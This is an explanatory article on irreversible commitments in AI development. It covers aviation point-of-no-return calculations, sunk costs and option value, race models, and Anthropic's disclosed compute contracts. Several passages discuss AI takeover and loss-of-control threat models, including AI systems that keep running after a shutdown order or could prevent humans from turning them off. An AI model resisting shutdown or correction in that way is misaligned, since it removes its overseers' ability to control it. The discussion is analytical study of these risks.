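# Irreversible commitments and loss of control in the build-up of AI capabilities

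## What makes a decision irreversible

An irreversible commitment is a decision that the people who made it can no longer undo, or could undo only with losses they could not bear. Companies that develop artificial intelligence make many decisions that are hard to undo. They buy chips and build data centres to house them, sign supply contracts that run for years, sell AI systems to customers who come to depend on them, and sometimes publish models that anyone can copy. Each of these steps adds to the reversal cost, which is everything an actor must give up, including money, to undo a decision. The point of no return is the moment after which a given actor can no longer undo a decision without losses it could not bear.

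Disputes over whether AI development has become irreversible often confuse three questions: whether a company can stop building more capable systems, whether governments can stop it, and whether people can still stop the AI systems themselves. The answers can differ. For example, a company deep in debt may be unable to halt its programme without failing, even though its engineers can still switch off every machine it owns.

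### The calculation that pilots make

The phrase "point of no return" comes from air navigation. SKYbrary's online flight-safety entry *Point of No Return (PNR)* defines it as the point at which an aircraft no longer has the fuel to return to the airfield it left and must continue to another destination. A navigator can calculate this point before take-off.

Suppose the aircraft carries fuel for E hours, covers the ground at speed O on the way out and would cover it at speed H on the way home. After t hours it is O × t from base and needs O × t / H hours to get back. The crew can turn round as long as the two times together do not exceed E. Setting t + O × t / H equal to E and solving for t gives

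t = E × H / (O + H)

which is the formula in *Point of No Return (PNR)* (2009), a post on an aviation blog. With 10 hours of fuel, 400 km/h outbound and 600 km/h home, t is 10 × 600 / 1,000, or 6 hours. The aircraft is then 2,400 km out, and the trip home at 600 km/h uses up the remaining 4 hours exactly.

Wind usually causes the difference between the two speeds. If the wind blows the other way, so that the aircraft flies out at 600 km/h and would return at 400 km/h, it reaches the point after only 4 hours, still 2,400 km out. In still air, at 500 km/h both ways, the point is slightly farther away, at 2,500 km. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, gives the distance as endurance multiplied by both speeds and divided by their sum.

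A sensible crew plans to land with fuel left, so the endurance in the formula should leave out a reserve. ANAC's *point of no return*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation authority, includes "a given safety margin of fuel" in its definition. SKYbrary does the same by subtracting a minimum quantity from the fuel at take-off before dividing by the hourly burn. In the example, an hour's reserve cuts E to 9 and brings the point forward by 36 minutes, to 5 hours 24 minutes. The threshold moves because somebody has decided how much risk to accept, even though the physics is unchanged.

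The point of no return also depends on what the crew assumes might go wrong. For a flight that loses an engine, SKYbrary divides the available fuel by the sum of the fuel burned per kilometre out and the fuel burned per kilometre back. At the speeds above, an aircraft with 50,000 kg of usable fuel that burns 5,000 kg an hour uses 12.5 kg per kilometre outbound and 8.3 kg homebound, which gives 2,400 km again. If it must fly home on one engine at 450 km/h, burning 4,500 kg an hour, the homebound figure rises to 10 kg and the limit falls to about 2,220 km. A crew 2,300 km out has therefore passed the point of no return if an engine fails, but not if both keep running.

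Barry Schiff, a columnist for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), doubts that the point of no return matters much to airliners. In AOPA's *Proficient Pilot*, he recalls a 1954 disaster film in which the navigator gravely announces that the flight has just passed it, and he asks why that should matter. By then an airliner is typically much nearer its destination than its departure point. Schiff prefers the equal time point, from which continuing and turning back take equally long. On a 3,500 km route at the speeds above, that point is 2,100 km out, three and a half hours from either end. At 2,400 km the aircraft can only just get home in 4 hours, but it can reach its destination in 2 hours 45 minutes, and few pilots would want to turn back. Schiff allows one exception, when the weather ahead makes it unwise to continue.

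That exception matters a good deal outside aviation. Being unable to turn back does harm only if what lies ahead is bad and there is no other option. SKYbrary's reasons for doing the calculation involve a lack of other options, such as a remote destination with no airfields on the way, or passengers so politically sensitive that landing in a third country would cause a diplomatic problem. In the second case, runways are within reach but the crew has ruled them out.

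A navigator can calculate the threshold from three known quantities, all of them necessary: the stock (fuel in the tanks), the rate of use (fuel burned per hour at known speeds) and the requirement (fuel needed to get home with a reserve). A company's treasurer may know the equivalents fairly well (cash in hand, monthly spending and the cost of getting out of contracts). When the stock is a government's ability to restrain an industry, nobody has a unit for it, let alone a way to measure it.

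### Four barriers, and whom they stop

Physical barriers to reversing a decision stop everyone, as no firm or state can recover fuel after burning it. Such barriers are rarer in AI than the word "irreversible" suggests, because people can unplug a data centre or scrap its chips. The clearest exception is information. Once a company has published a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks, and no single government could find them all.

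Financial barriers depend far more on the actor. Stopping may cost a firm more than it owns, because it would have to repay its lenders and compensate its suppliers. Only costs still to come count here, since money already spent is a sunk cost that the firm cannot recover by stopping or by continuing. A government can often bear a bill that would bankrupt the firm, or can change the law so that the bill never falls due. Bankruptcy is also a kind of stop, but an unreliable one, since the creditors who take over the chips may keep running them.

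A reversal can also fail because nobody can verify it. If a state announces that it has halted its largest training runs and its rival can't check, the rival has reason to act as though the runs were continuing. This technical barrier mostly affects governments that want to stop together. A firm generally knows whether it has halted its own work, even if it can't be sure that no employee kept a copy of the weights. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is among those whose hopes depend on overcoming the barrier. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the write-up of an interview, he puts the odds of a good outcome involving international coordination and hardware verification at roughly 25–30%.

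Political barriers are the hardest to attribute to any one actor. An actor facing one has the legal power and the money, and could check the result, but cannot get the consent it needs from a board, a parliamentary majority or an ally. A government as a whole may be able to stop an industry even though no single minister can. A political barrier can also disappear within weeks after an election or a disaster, whereas a change in public feeling cannot bring back burned fuel. The barriers also reinforce one another. Legislators who doubt that a foreign rival will stop are less willing to make their own firms stop, and a firm with large debts has more reason to lobby them.

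The claim that AI development is past the point of no return is incomplete unless it specifies which actor can't go back and what prevents it. For example, stopping alone may well be too damaging for any one company at a time when governments could still stop the companies.

### Kokotajlo's argument about the date

The best-known use of the phrase in writing about AI risk concerns influence rather than money. People who expect dangerous AI soon advise one another against career plans that take years to produce results, because an AI takeover might come first. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) argues that they should plan instead around the date when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. If takeover means that AI systems hold political power and give humans orders, the last chance to prevent it may pass well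 before takeover happens.

He sketched three ways that could happen with no AI in charge of anything. In the first, a developer has built an AI that outperforms humans generally and has kept it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), and competitors who can't be persuaded of the danger in time are about to build and release their own. In the second, limited AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their improvement. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so factional that neither governments nor AI developers will take a warning seriously.

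Each of these stories is mainly about a political barrier. In the first, the developer may still have its own system safely contained, but nobody can stop everyone else in time. The second and third don't require a system that could resist its operators. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore about people losing the power to steer one another, and it could be true even if every AI system could still be shut down.

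Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about climate change. Because the effects arrive so late, what matters is the "time of action", when somebody can still do something. The aircraft example has the same lag. Six hours out, the plane has four hours of fuel left and is flying normally. If every runway ahead has closed, the crew can no longer get home, but nothing on board will go wrong until the tenth hour. In a follow-up essay, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that the loss of influence could reasonably come before world economic output starts to grow noticeably faster than usual. If he is right, anyone who waits for a change in growth statistics could be too late to act.

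Readers who commented on the 2020 post mostly accepted that the chance to prevent something ends before the thing happens, but one objected to the idea that this moment has a fixed date. Suppose a 1 kg ball is in free fall. The moment when it becomes too late to stop it hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. A net that can absorb a momentum of 49 kg·m/s will catch the ball during roughly the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong will catch it during roughly the first ten. On this view, a point of no return exists only relative to the means available to the planner. Influence over AI is also far messier than a falling ball. The critic thought that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should place most of the loss in the past, with a little of it when OpenAI was founded, a little in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the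 problem, and so on back to the ancient Greeks.

Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this. His post says that control might decline over several years and may already have begun to, and the later essay says the point of no return will probably be "an extended period". In the comments he added that he measures loss against the influence people have today, so earlier losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone.

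This answer deals with Wiener and the Greeks but creates another difficulty. If influence halves every two years, it falls to a tenth of today's level in about 6.6 years and to a hundredth in about 13.3, so the date depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Worse, someone who repeats the one-tenth calculation next year, starting from next year's smaller influence, will again find the point 6.6 years away. Under a steady decline, a point of no return defined this way never arrives. It marks a real event only if influence drops sharply at some stage, and whether it will is an empirical question.

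Another commenter noted that as time passes, people become less able to change course but better able to see where they are heading. This is the usual tension behind option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Kokotajlo is right that people lose the means of preventing a disaster before it happens, and this is a useful point. They lose some of those means at definite moments, such as when a company signs a contract or uploads a file. But his idea of a single date does not hold up. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask how much harder a particular step makes it to reverse course, and for whom, than to ask whether "we" have crossed a line.

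### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. It is a matter of degree, and official definitions differ on how severe the outcome must be. Still, this basic meaning is enough to distinguish it from a firm's or a government's inability to stop building up AI capabilities.

If nobody with the authority to shut a system down will give the order, because a shutdown would ruin the company or bring down the government, the obstacle is financial or political. If somebody gives the order and technicians carry it out, but the system keeps running, perhaps on copies that nobody can trace, people have lost control of it. Either condition can occur without the other. A firm with no debts and a patient board could be entirely free to abandon its programme and still lose control of one system through carelessness.

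Gabriel Alfour makes nearly the same distinction in *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*. He defines a "hard" point of no return, when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off, and a "soft" one, when people could in principle turn them off but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". He expects the soft point to come first and considers it roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one.

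A reader replied that political will comes and goes. A Chinese leader might decide that advanced AI must be stopped and rally the country behind him, or mass unemployment might bring an anti-AI party to power in a democracy. The reader asked in what sense, then, there is no return. Alfour answered that he meant a state in which the industry has captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern remains, which is a stronger condition than a present lack of will.

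The answer saves the concept but makes it hard to apply, because legislators who decline to act and legislators who no longer can act look much alike from outside, at least until a crisis tests them. The claim that the two points are about equally irrecoverable also needs more support than Alfour gives it. A captured government may still fall, and its successor could then turn the machines off, which no government could do after the hard point.

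## Sunk costs and the value of waiting

A company that should never have built something may still be right to keep using it. Suppose a firm is considering a data centre that would cost $10bn to build and $2bn a year to run. The firm could resell it for $3bn straight after building it, but it would be worthless after five years, when it wears out. If we ignore interest, the $10bn comes to $2bn a year, so the firm should build only if it expects revenue above $4bn a year.

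Once the firm has built the data centre, it can recover only the $3bn that a buyer would pay. That is worth $0.6bn a year over five years, so running the data centre is better than selling it as long as revenue exceeds $2.6bn a year. Suppose the firm expected revenue of $5bn a year and gets $3bn. Over five years it collects $15bn, spends $10bn on running costs and keeps $5bn, which is $2bn more than it would get from a sale. The project still loses $5bn overall, but the loss would be $7bn if the firm sold the data centre.

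Economists call the gap between the two triggers hysteresis, a general term for an effect that outlasts its cause. If revenue rises to $4.5bn, the firm builds the data centre. If revenue later falls to $3.5bn, the firm keeps it running, even though nobody would build one at that level. The gap of $1.4bn a year is the $7bn that the firm can't recover, divided by five. If there were no second-hand market, the firm would keep running the data centre until revenue fell to $2bn.

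Uncertainty about future revenue widens the gap. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. An idle firm can pay to enter, which gives it the option to leave, and an active firm can pay to leave, which gives it the option to enter again. Both have reason to wait, because the price may soon reverse. The firm therefore enters only at a price above its running cost plus interest on the cost of entry, and leaves only at a price below its running cost minus interest on the cost of exit. In the numerical solutions, hysteresis was significant even with small sunk costs. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) offers this as an explanation of why real firms absorb operating losses for long periods before they close.

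Research projects may not follow the same pattern. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a research project with unpredictable results and finds that the firm may abandon it sooner than the standard calculation recommends, sometimes while still expecting a profit. An AI company could therefore be slow to switch off its data centres but quick to drop a research programme that runs on them.

### What it is worth to wait

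When a decision is hard to undo, there is also a reason to wait before making it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for wild land. A planner who develops a valley can't restore it later. If the planner will learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has a value beyond its expected benefits, because they can still decide whether to develop it after they learn more. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year, and neither argument assumes that the planner dislikes risk.

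The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from environmental economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present.

Suppose the data centre will bring in either $6bn or $3bn a year, with equal chances, and the firm will know which in a year's time. Building now earns $10bn in the good case and loses $5bn in the bad one, for an expected profit of $2.5bn, so by the usual test the firm should go ahead. But if it waits a year and builds only in the good case, it has an even chance of earning $10bn and otherwise loses nothing, for an expected profit of $5bn. The option to wait is worth $2.5bn because it gives the firm an even chance of avoiding a $5bn loss. Waiting would be worth nothing if the firm would learn nothing during the year, or if it could always resell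 the data centre at full price.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned this reasoning into a rule for investors in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their version of option value is slightly different. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how the two versions relate. They are equal in the example because a year's delay costs the firm nothing. When delay has a cost, Dixit and Pindyck's figure is what remains after subtracting it.

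Suppose the value V of a finished project drifts and fluctuates at random, and the firm can invest a fixed sum I at any time it likes. The conventional rule is to invest once V exceeds I. Dixit and Pindyck's rule is to invest only when

V > β/(β − 1) × I

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value, and δ is the payout rate, the income the firm forgoes each year by not owning the project, as a share of the project's value. The multiple β/(β − 1) is always above one, because a firm that invests gives up the option to wait and needs compensation for it.

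With r and δ both at 4%, the terms in r − δ vanish. At a volatility of 20% (σ² = 0.04), β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2), or 2, so the multiple is 2 and the firm should wait until a $10bn project is worth $20bn. At 40% volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7. A higher payout rate lowers the multiple, because the firm forgoes more income while it waits. If the payout rate doubles to 8% and volatility stays at 20%, the multiple drops to about 1.4.

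Few investments seem to have a less predictable value than AI computing capacity, so by this rule alone companies should be reluctant to build it. But the rule assumes that the opportunity will still be there if the firm waits. In a fast-moving market, delay may cost far more than 4% a year, and a rival may take the opportunity altogether.

### When a rival may move first

Economists study this situation with option games, in which several players each hold an option to invest and one player's move reduces what is left for the others. The fear of coming second pushes each player to invest earlier than it would alone. But in a 2002 model of competing research firms, Weeds found that enough volatility and technological risk can lead both rivals to hold back from investing.

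Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applied the approach to a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays I. With probability π the system is aligned and produces a prize V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

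leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys once leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the trigger, V = I / [(1 − 2S)π], does not depend on D.

As an invented example, suppose I is 10, π is 80%, D is 100, and the winner takes everything. The players race to deploy as soon as the prize is worth 12.5. A player who deployed only when the prize justified its own expected losses would wait until 37.5, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the catastrophe does twice as much damage, the thresholds of 37.5 and 62.5 rise to 62.5 and 112.5, but the players still race to deploy at 12.5.

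A player who thinks its rival is careless will move even sooner. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the trigger falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and a larger catastrophe would lower it further. Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either with a penalty only for whoever deploys an unsafe system or with a guaranteed share for the loser. In this example, a 40% share would raise the trigger to 62.5, the same as the planner's.

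The result depends heavily on what happens when one player holds back. In Tan's equations the rival then deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the risk. If both held back, each would get zero, which is better than an expected loss. Lisa Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found in a 2025 model that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have yet to start racing, whereas his players assume that the rival is already accelerating. That assumption concerns what governments and firms believe about each other, and better verification could change those beliefs. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would ease the pressure while a rival was clearly far behind, though a laggard who saw the leader about to deploy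 might rush.

Unlike the investment rule, Tan's model compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, so its triggers do not depend on volatility. Tan leaves pricing the option to wait to future research. He shows that a rival can remove the reason to wait when the winner takes everything. It remains an open question how much of a multiple of 2 or 3.7 would be left in a race where second place is also worth winning.

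### A technology that may prove harmful

Waiting can benefit society even when it doesn't benefit the firm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful and hard to remove. In their model, each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, in which case every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

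Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come, and the number of sectors that have switched doesn't affect how fast that likelihood falls. A planner who maximises expected output minus damage should move a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the current risk of disaster, times the chance that the sector would be stuck, times the long-run loss from being stuck. The safest sectors switch first, and adoption speeds up as disaster comes to seem less likely.

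In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance of a disaster, an expected arrival time of 20 years if it comes, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60.

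A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because its capacity for damage also grows faster. Another reason is that when output is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little of its total discounted value. In the early years, the extra productivity can still justify faster adoption. By the paper's formula, about 5% of sectors should have switched by year 20 in the fast case and about 3% in the slow one. After that, the risk of permanent damage outweighs the extra productivity.

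The size of the effect depends heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's choice to discount the future at 4% a year. At 2.6% growth, a permanent stream of damage counts for about 71 times its first year's amount. At 3.8% growth, it counts for 500 times that amount, because growth is so close to the discount rate. The paradox also requires damage that exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The case for some delay is stronger than the case for a 60-year delay. Private firms would still adopt too early in this model, because they bear only part of the harm.

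The more serious dispute is over how people learn. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that if regulators discover harms only by watching AI in use, the argument generally favours faster adoption, because problems would then be found sooner. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) had already raised this difficulty in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointing out that Arrow and Fisher (1974) had assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption can fail, since people learn little about what a dam would do to a valley by leaving the valley untouched.

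Both kinds of learning probably matter for AI, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm can scale its technology up but never down, and it learns both from scaling and from the passage of time. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm. They find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome by setting a speed limit, which caps how far the technology can scale in each period, and revising it as evidence comes in. The firm may choose to scale more slowly than the cap allows, and society gains when it does, because a firm that worries less about harm than society does would wait only when waiting is also better for society. In practice, the difficulty is that a regulator needs some measure of scale before it can set a cap.

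Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use what the trial reveals to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. A trial answers much of Gans's objection, because people learn about the system by using it before everyone depends on it. It works only if the regulator can end it, so publishing the model's weights cannot serve as a trial.

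### The psychology of past spending

People often let money they can't recover influence their decisions, unlike the decision-makers described so far. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students, who played a financial executive at an imaginary company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10m for research, while the others read that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then learned that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20m between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13m on average, while the other groups gave the chosen division roughly $8m to $10m.

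In Staw's experiment, the first $10m had already been spent in every case, but participants who were personally responsible for a bad choice put more money into it afterwards, which is why psychologists call the pattern escalation of commitment. The result also suggests that a new chief executive may find it easier to stop a failing programme than the person who started it.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer looked more directly at money in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They randomly assigned 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 4.1 tickets each, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. The difference faded in the second half. In another experiment, they asked people to imagine running a company that had spent $9m of a $10m budget on a plane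 invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last $1m. When the question didn't mention earlier spending, only 10 of 60 said they would put $1m into such a plane.

The plane question doesn't separate the amount spent from closeness to completion, since a project that has used 90% of its budget is also nearly finished. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two in experiments published in 1993 and found that closeness to completion, rather than the amount spent, drove people's willingness to continue. Continuing for that reason can be sensible, because a data centre that needs another $1bn is worth finishing at much lower revenue than one that still needs $10bn.

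Later work supports a real but fairly modest effect. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that both sunk costs and responsibility for the original decision tend to increase further commitment. In the Many Labs project (2014), a replication effort with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants, people were somewhat more willing (by about 0.3 standard deviations) to attend a football match in freezing weather if they imagined having paid for the ticket. Field experiments with real money have given the theory less support. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues found that paying more for a water purifier did not make households more likely to use it. These settings are quite different from a board deciding on billions of dollars of equipment, with lenders and shareholders watching, so escalation is a plausible part of the explanation for the AI build-up, but the evidence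 is too indirect to rely on heavily.

### The next data centre

Sunk costs can explain why a company keeps running existing facilities, but they give a rational company no reason to build more. At revenue of $3bn a year, the firm in the example should keep its first data centre open, but a second would lose $5bn, as the first did. Earlier spending can make the second one cheaper. If $2bn of the original spending went on land and a grid connection that both can use, the second costs $8bn and is worth building above $3.6bn a year instead of $4bn. The decision still depends on future costs and revenue. A company that keeps building at $3bn a year must expect revenue to rise, fear a competitor or be letting past spending influence its decision. A contract that obliges it to pay for electricity it doesn't use would make closing the first data centre even less attractive, but wouldn't improve the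 case for a second with its own power supply.

A government that wants to slow the build-up can use the gap between the triggers. Suppose each data centre earns $4.5bn a year and the government imposes an annual tax of $1bn on each. The remaining $3.5bn would be too little to justify building a new data centre but more than enough to keep the old ones open, so the tax would only halt construction.

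## Contracts that oblige AI companies to keep paying

A company can commit itself to an unrecoverable cost before spending any money, by signing a contract to pay later. Suppose the firm in the data-centre example rents the building and chips for $2bn a year for five years, instead of buying them for $10bn, and can neither cancel nor sublet. It owes the rent even if it closes, so it should close only if revenue falls below its running costs, which are also $2bn a year. The same would be true if it owned the data centre but couldn't resell it.

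The rent has more effect on whether the firm survives. At revenue of $3bn a year, the firm has $1bn left after running costs, which is $1bn short of the $2bn rent. Switching everything off would be worse, because the firm would then have to find the full $2bn. A firm that had bought the data centre with its own cash could shut down without owing anything.

If the firm could cancel on 90 days' notice, it would owe only $0.5bn in rent after deciding to leave, so it should leave once it expected revenue to stay below about $4bn a year. Renting became worthwhile at that same level, so the hysteresis would almost disappear.

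### Anthropic's contracts, from hardest to easiest to leave

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed many of its contracts as it prepared to go public. It filed its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Most of the exit terms in the table below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the updated amounts come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*.

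| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2bn | To May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
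| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or commits a serious breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Either side can now end $34.9bn of it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, later chips | Estimated $125–150bn | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not disclosed; payment depends on the capacity supplied |

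Broadcom's leases are the hardest to leave because neither side can cancel unless there is a default. They cover TPUs, the specialised AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom produces.

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are almost as firm, although they set a minimum spend instead of a rent. According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic used only $80bn of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still have to pay the other $30bn. Both the leases and the minimum-spend contracts are non-cancellable commitments, meaning the buyer must pay whether or not it uses what it bought.

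Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out AI computing, and what Anthropic owes them depends on what they deliver. Nscale, for example, can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

The SpaceX contract is one of the largest in the table and among the easiest to leave. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary (formerly xAI) about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity arrives in December 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. From then on, Anthropic is committed to paying only about $9bn of the $120.5bn headline figure at any time. SpaceX can also cancel to take the chips back. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he wanted that flexibility in case his own company needed them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic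 With Chilling AI Warning*.

Anthropic expects to pay the chipmaker AMD more than $20bn under a contract it can leave only if AMD commits a serious breach, but the contract doesn't commit it to a fixed dollar amount. Amazon's option to invest another $20bn in Anthropic is less binding, because Amazon can let it lapse. OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500bn on their Stargate project, but such announcements bind nobody until the companies sign contracts for particular sites and equipment.

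### Why the published totals differ

Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September 2026 and reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518bn with six partners. The figure covers about a decade, not a single year as some newspapers have reported. About 80% of it was non-cancellable or due regardless of usage, according to the Reuters report, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

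By the amounts in that report, the 80% consists of $161.2bn for Broadcom, $111.1bn for Google, $110bn for Amazon and $31.4bn for Microsoft, which come to $413.7bn. The rest is up to $84.5bn for xAI, largely cancellable on 90 days' notice, and about $20bn for AMD. The six add up to $518bn, which sounds like a minimum but includes the maximum for xAI, which Anthropic may never reach.

A month later, Tom's Hardware added up the contracts in the public version and got $782–807bn. Larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google account for about $53bn of the increase. Nscale and Lambda, which were not among the six partners, add $86bn. The remaining $125–150bn is Anthropic's estimate for chips due between 2028 and 2031. MarketWatch also got $807bn, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautioned that this figure mixes firm commitments with potential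 spending. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, *Fortune* reached $542–567bn by adding the same chip estimate to a narrower set of contracts worth $417bn.

Anthropic reported on 2 November that its purchase commitments and leases totalled $895.4bn, and raised the figure to $900.9bn eight days later. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the total includes payments as late as 2045 but leaves out a further $150–175bn under agreements without fixed amounts. Only $70.7bn falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6bn by the end of 2030.

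About $213.8bn of the $895.4bn is in contracts that a party can already terminate, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance or a site, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That would make 76% of the total firm, close to the share in the Reuters report. However, it is unclear how Anthropic counted the SpaceX contract. Only $4.3bn of the conditional amount falls due in the first year, and SpaceX alone would charge that much in about six weeks at the full rate, so the conditional amount may leave this contract out. If Anthropic counted the whole $120.5bn SpaceX contract as firm, the share it can't escape is nearer two-thirds.

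### Ordering before the customers arrive

Anthropic books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A company that stopped ordering in December 2026 could therefore keep gaining capacity until mid-2028, or longer if some contracts had later delivery dates. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55bn at the end of 2025 to about $314bn nine months later.

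Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had $13.8bn of orders in hand at the end of September, about a fifth of what it owed suppliers over the following year.

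Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because demand grew faster than the capacity it had ordered. If demand fell, this ratio would fall too, since Anthropic would still owe the same amount for computing.

Ordering too little is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic ran short of computing capacity and bought $5.0bn of it under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The difference is roughly what an AI company must pay to avoid a long commitment. A company that wanted to be able to exit quickly could rent more of its computing this way, but it would make less money than rivals that committed for years,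 at least while demand kept growing.

### Commitments across the industry

The companies that supply computing have made long commitments of their own. Reuters found that Microsoft ($329bn), Meta ($279bn), Oracle ($260bn), Amazon ($137bn) and Alphabet ($85bn) had promised to pay a total of about $1.09tn under leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres (*AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, The Spokesman-Review, 2026). Meta signed leases for another $68bn in July. Amazon's figure is harder to compare with the others because it also covers warehouses, offices and aircraft.

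Oracle looks the most exposed. Its new leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, much longer than the chips inside the buildings are likely to last. Oracle has warned that the leases may not match the length of its customers' contracts. If a customer leaves after five years, Oracle could still owe a decade or more of rent.

These sums are larger than the equivalent debt, because companies report payments on future leases without discounting them, whereas a lease on the balance sheet appears at its present value. If Oracle paid its $260bn in equal annual instalments over 17 years, the present value at 6% interest would be about $160bn, still more than four times the $38bn of lease liabilities it had already recorded.

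*The Wall Street Journal* estimated a larger total, of roughly $3tn in AI spending and commitments that nine companies had beyond what appeared on their balance sheets. Its article, which Mint republished, argued that the quarterly investment figures fall far short of what companies have promised. A commentary in the National Law Review accepts the estimate as a measure of scale but questions adding the parts together, because companies define purchase commitments differently, some can cancel before they pay, and some payments are due next year while others are due decades from now. The commentary also rejects comparisons with Enron, the energy company that hid its debts, because the AI companies disclosed these commitments in their filings.

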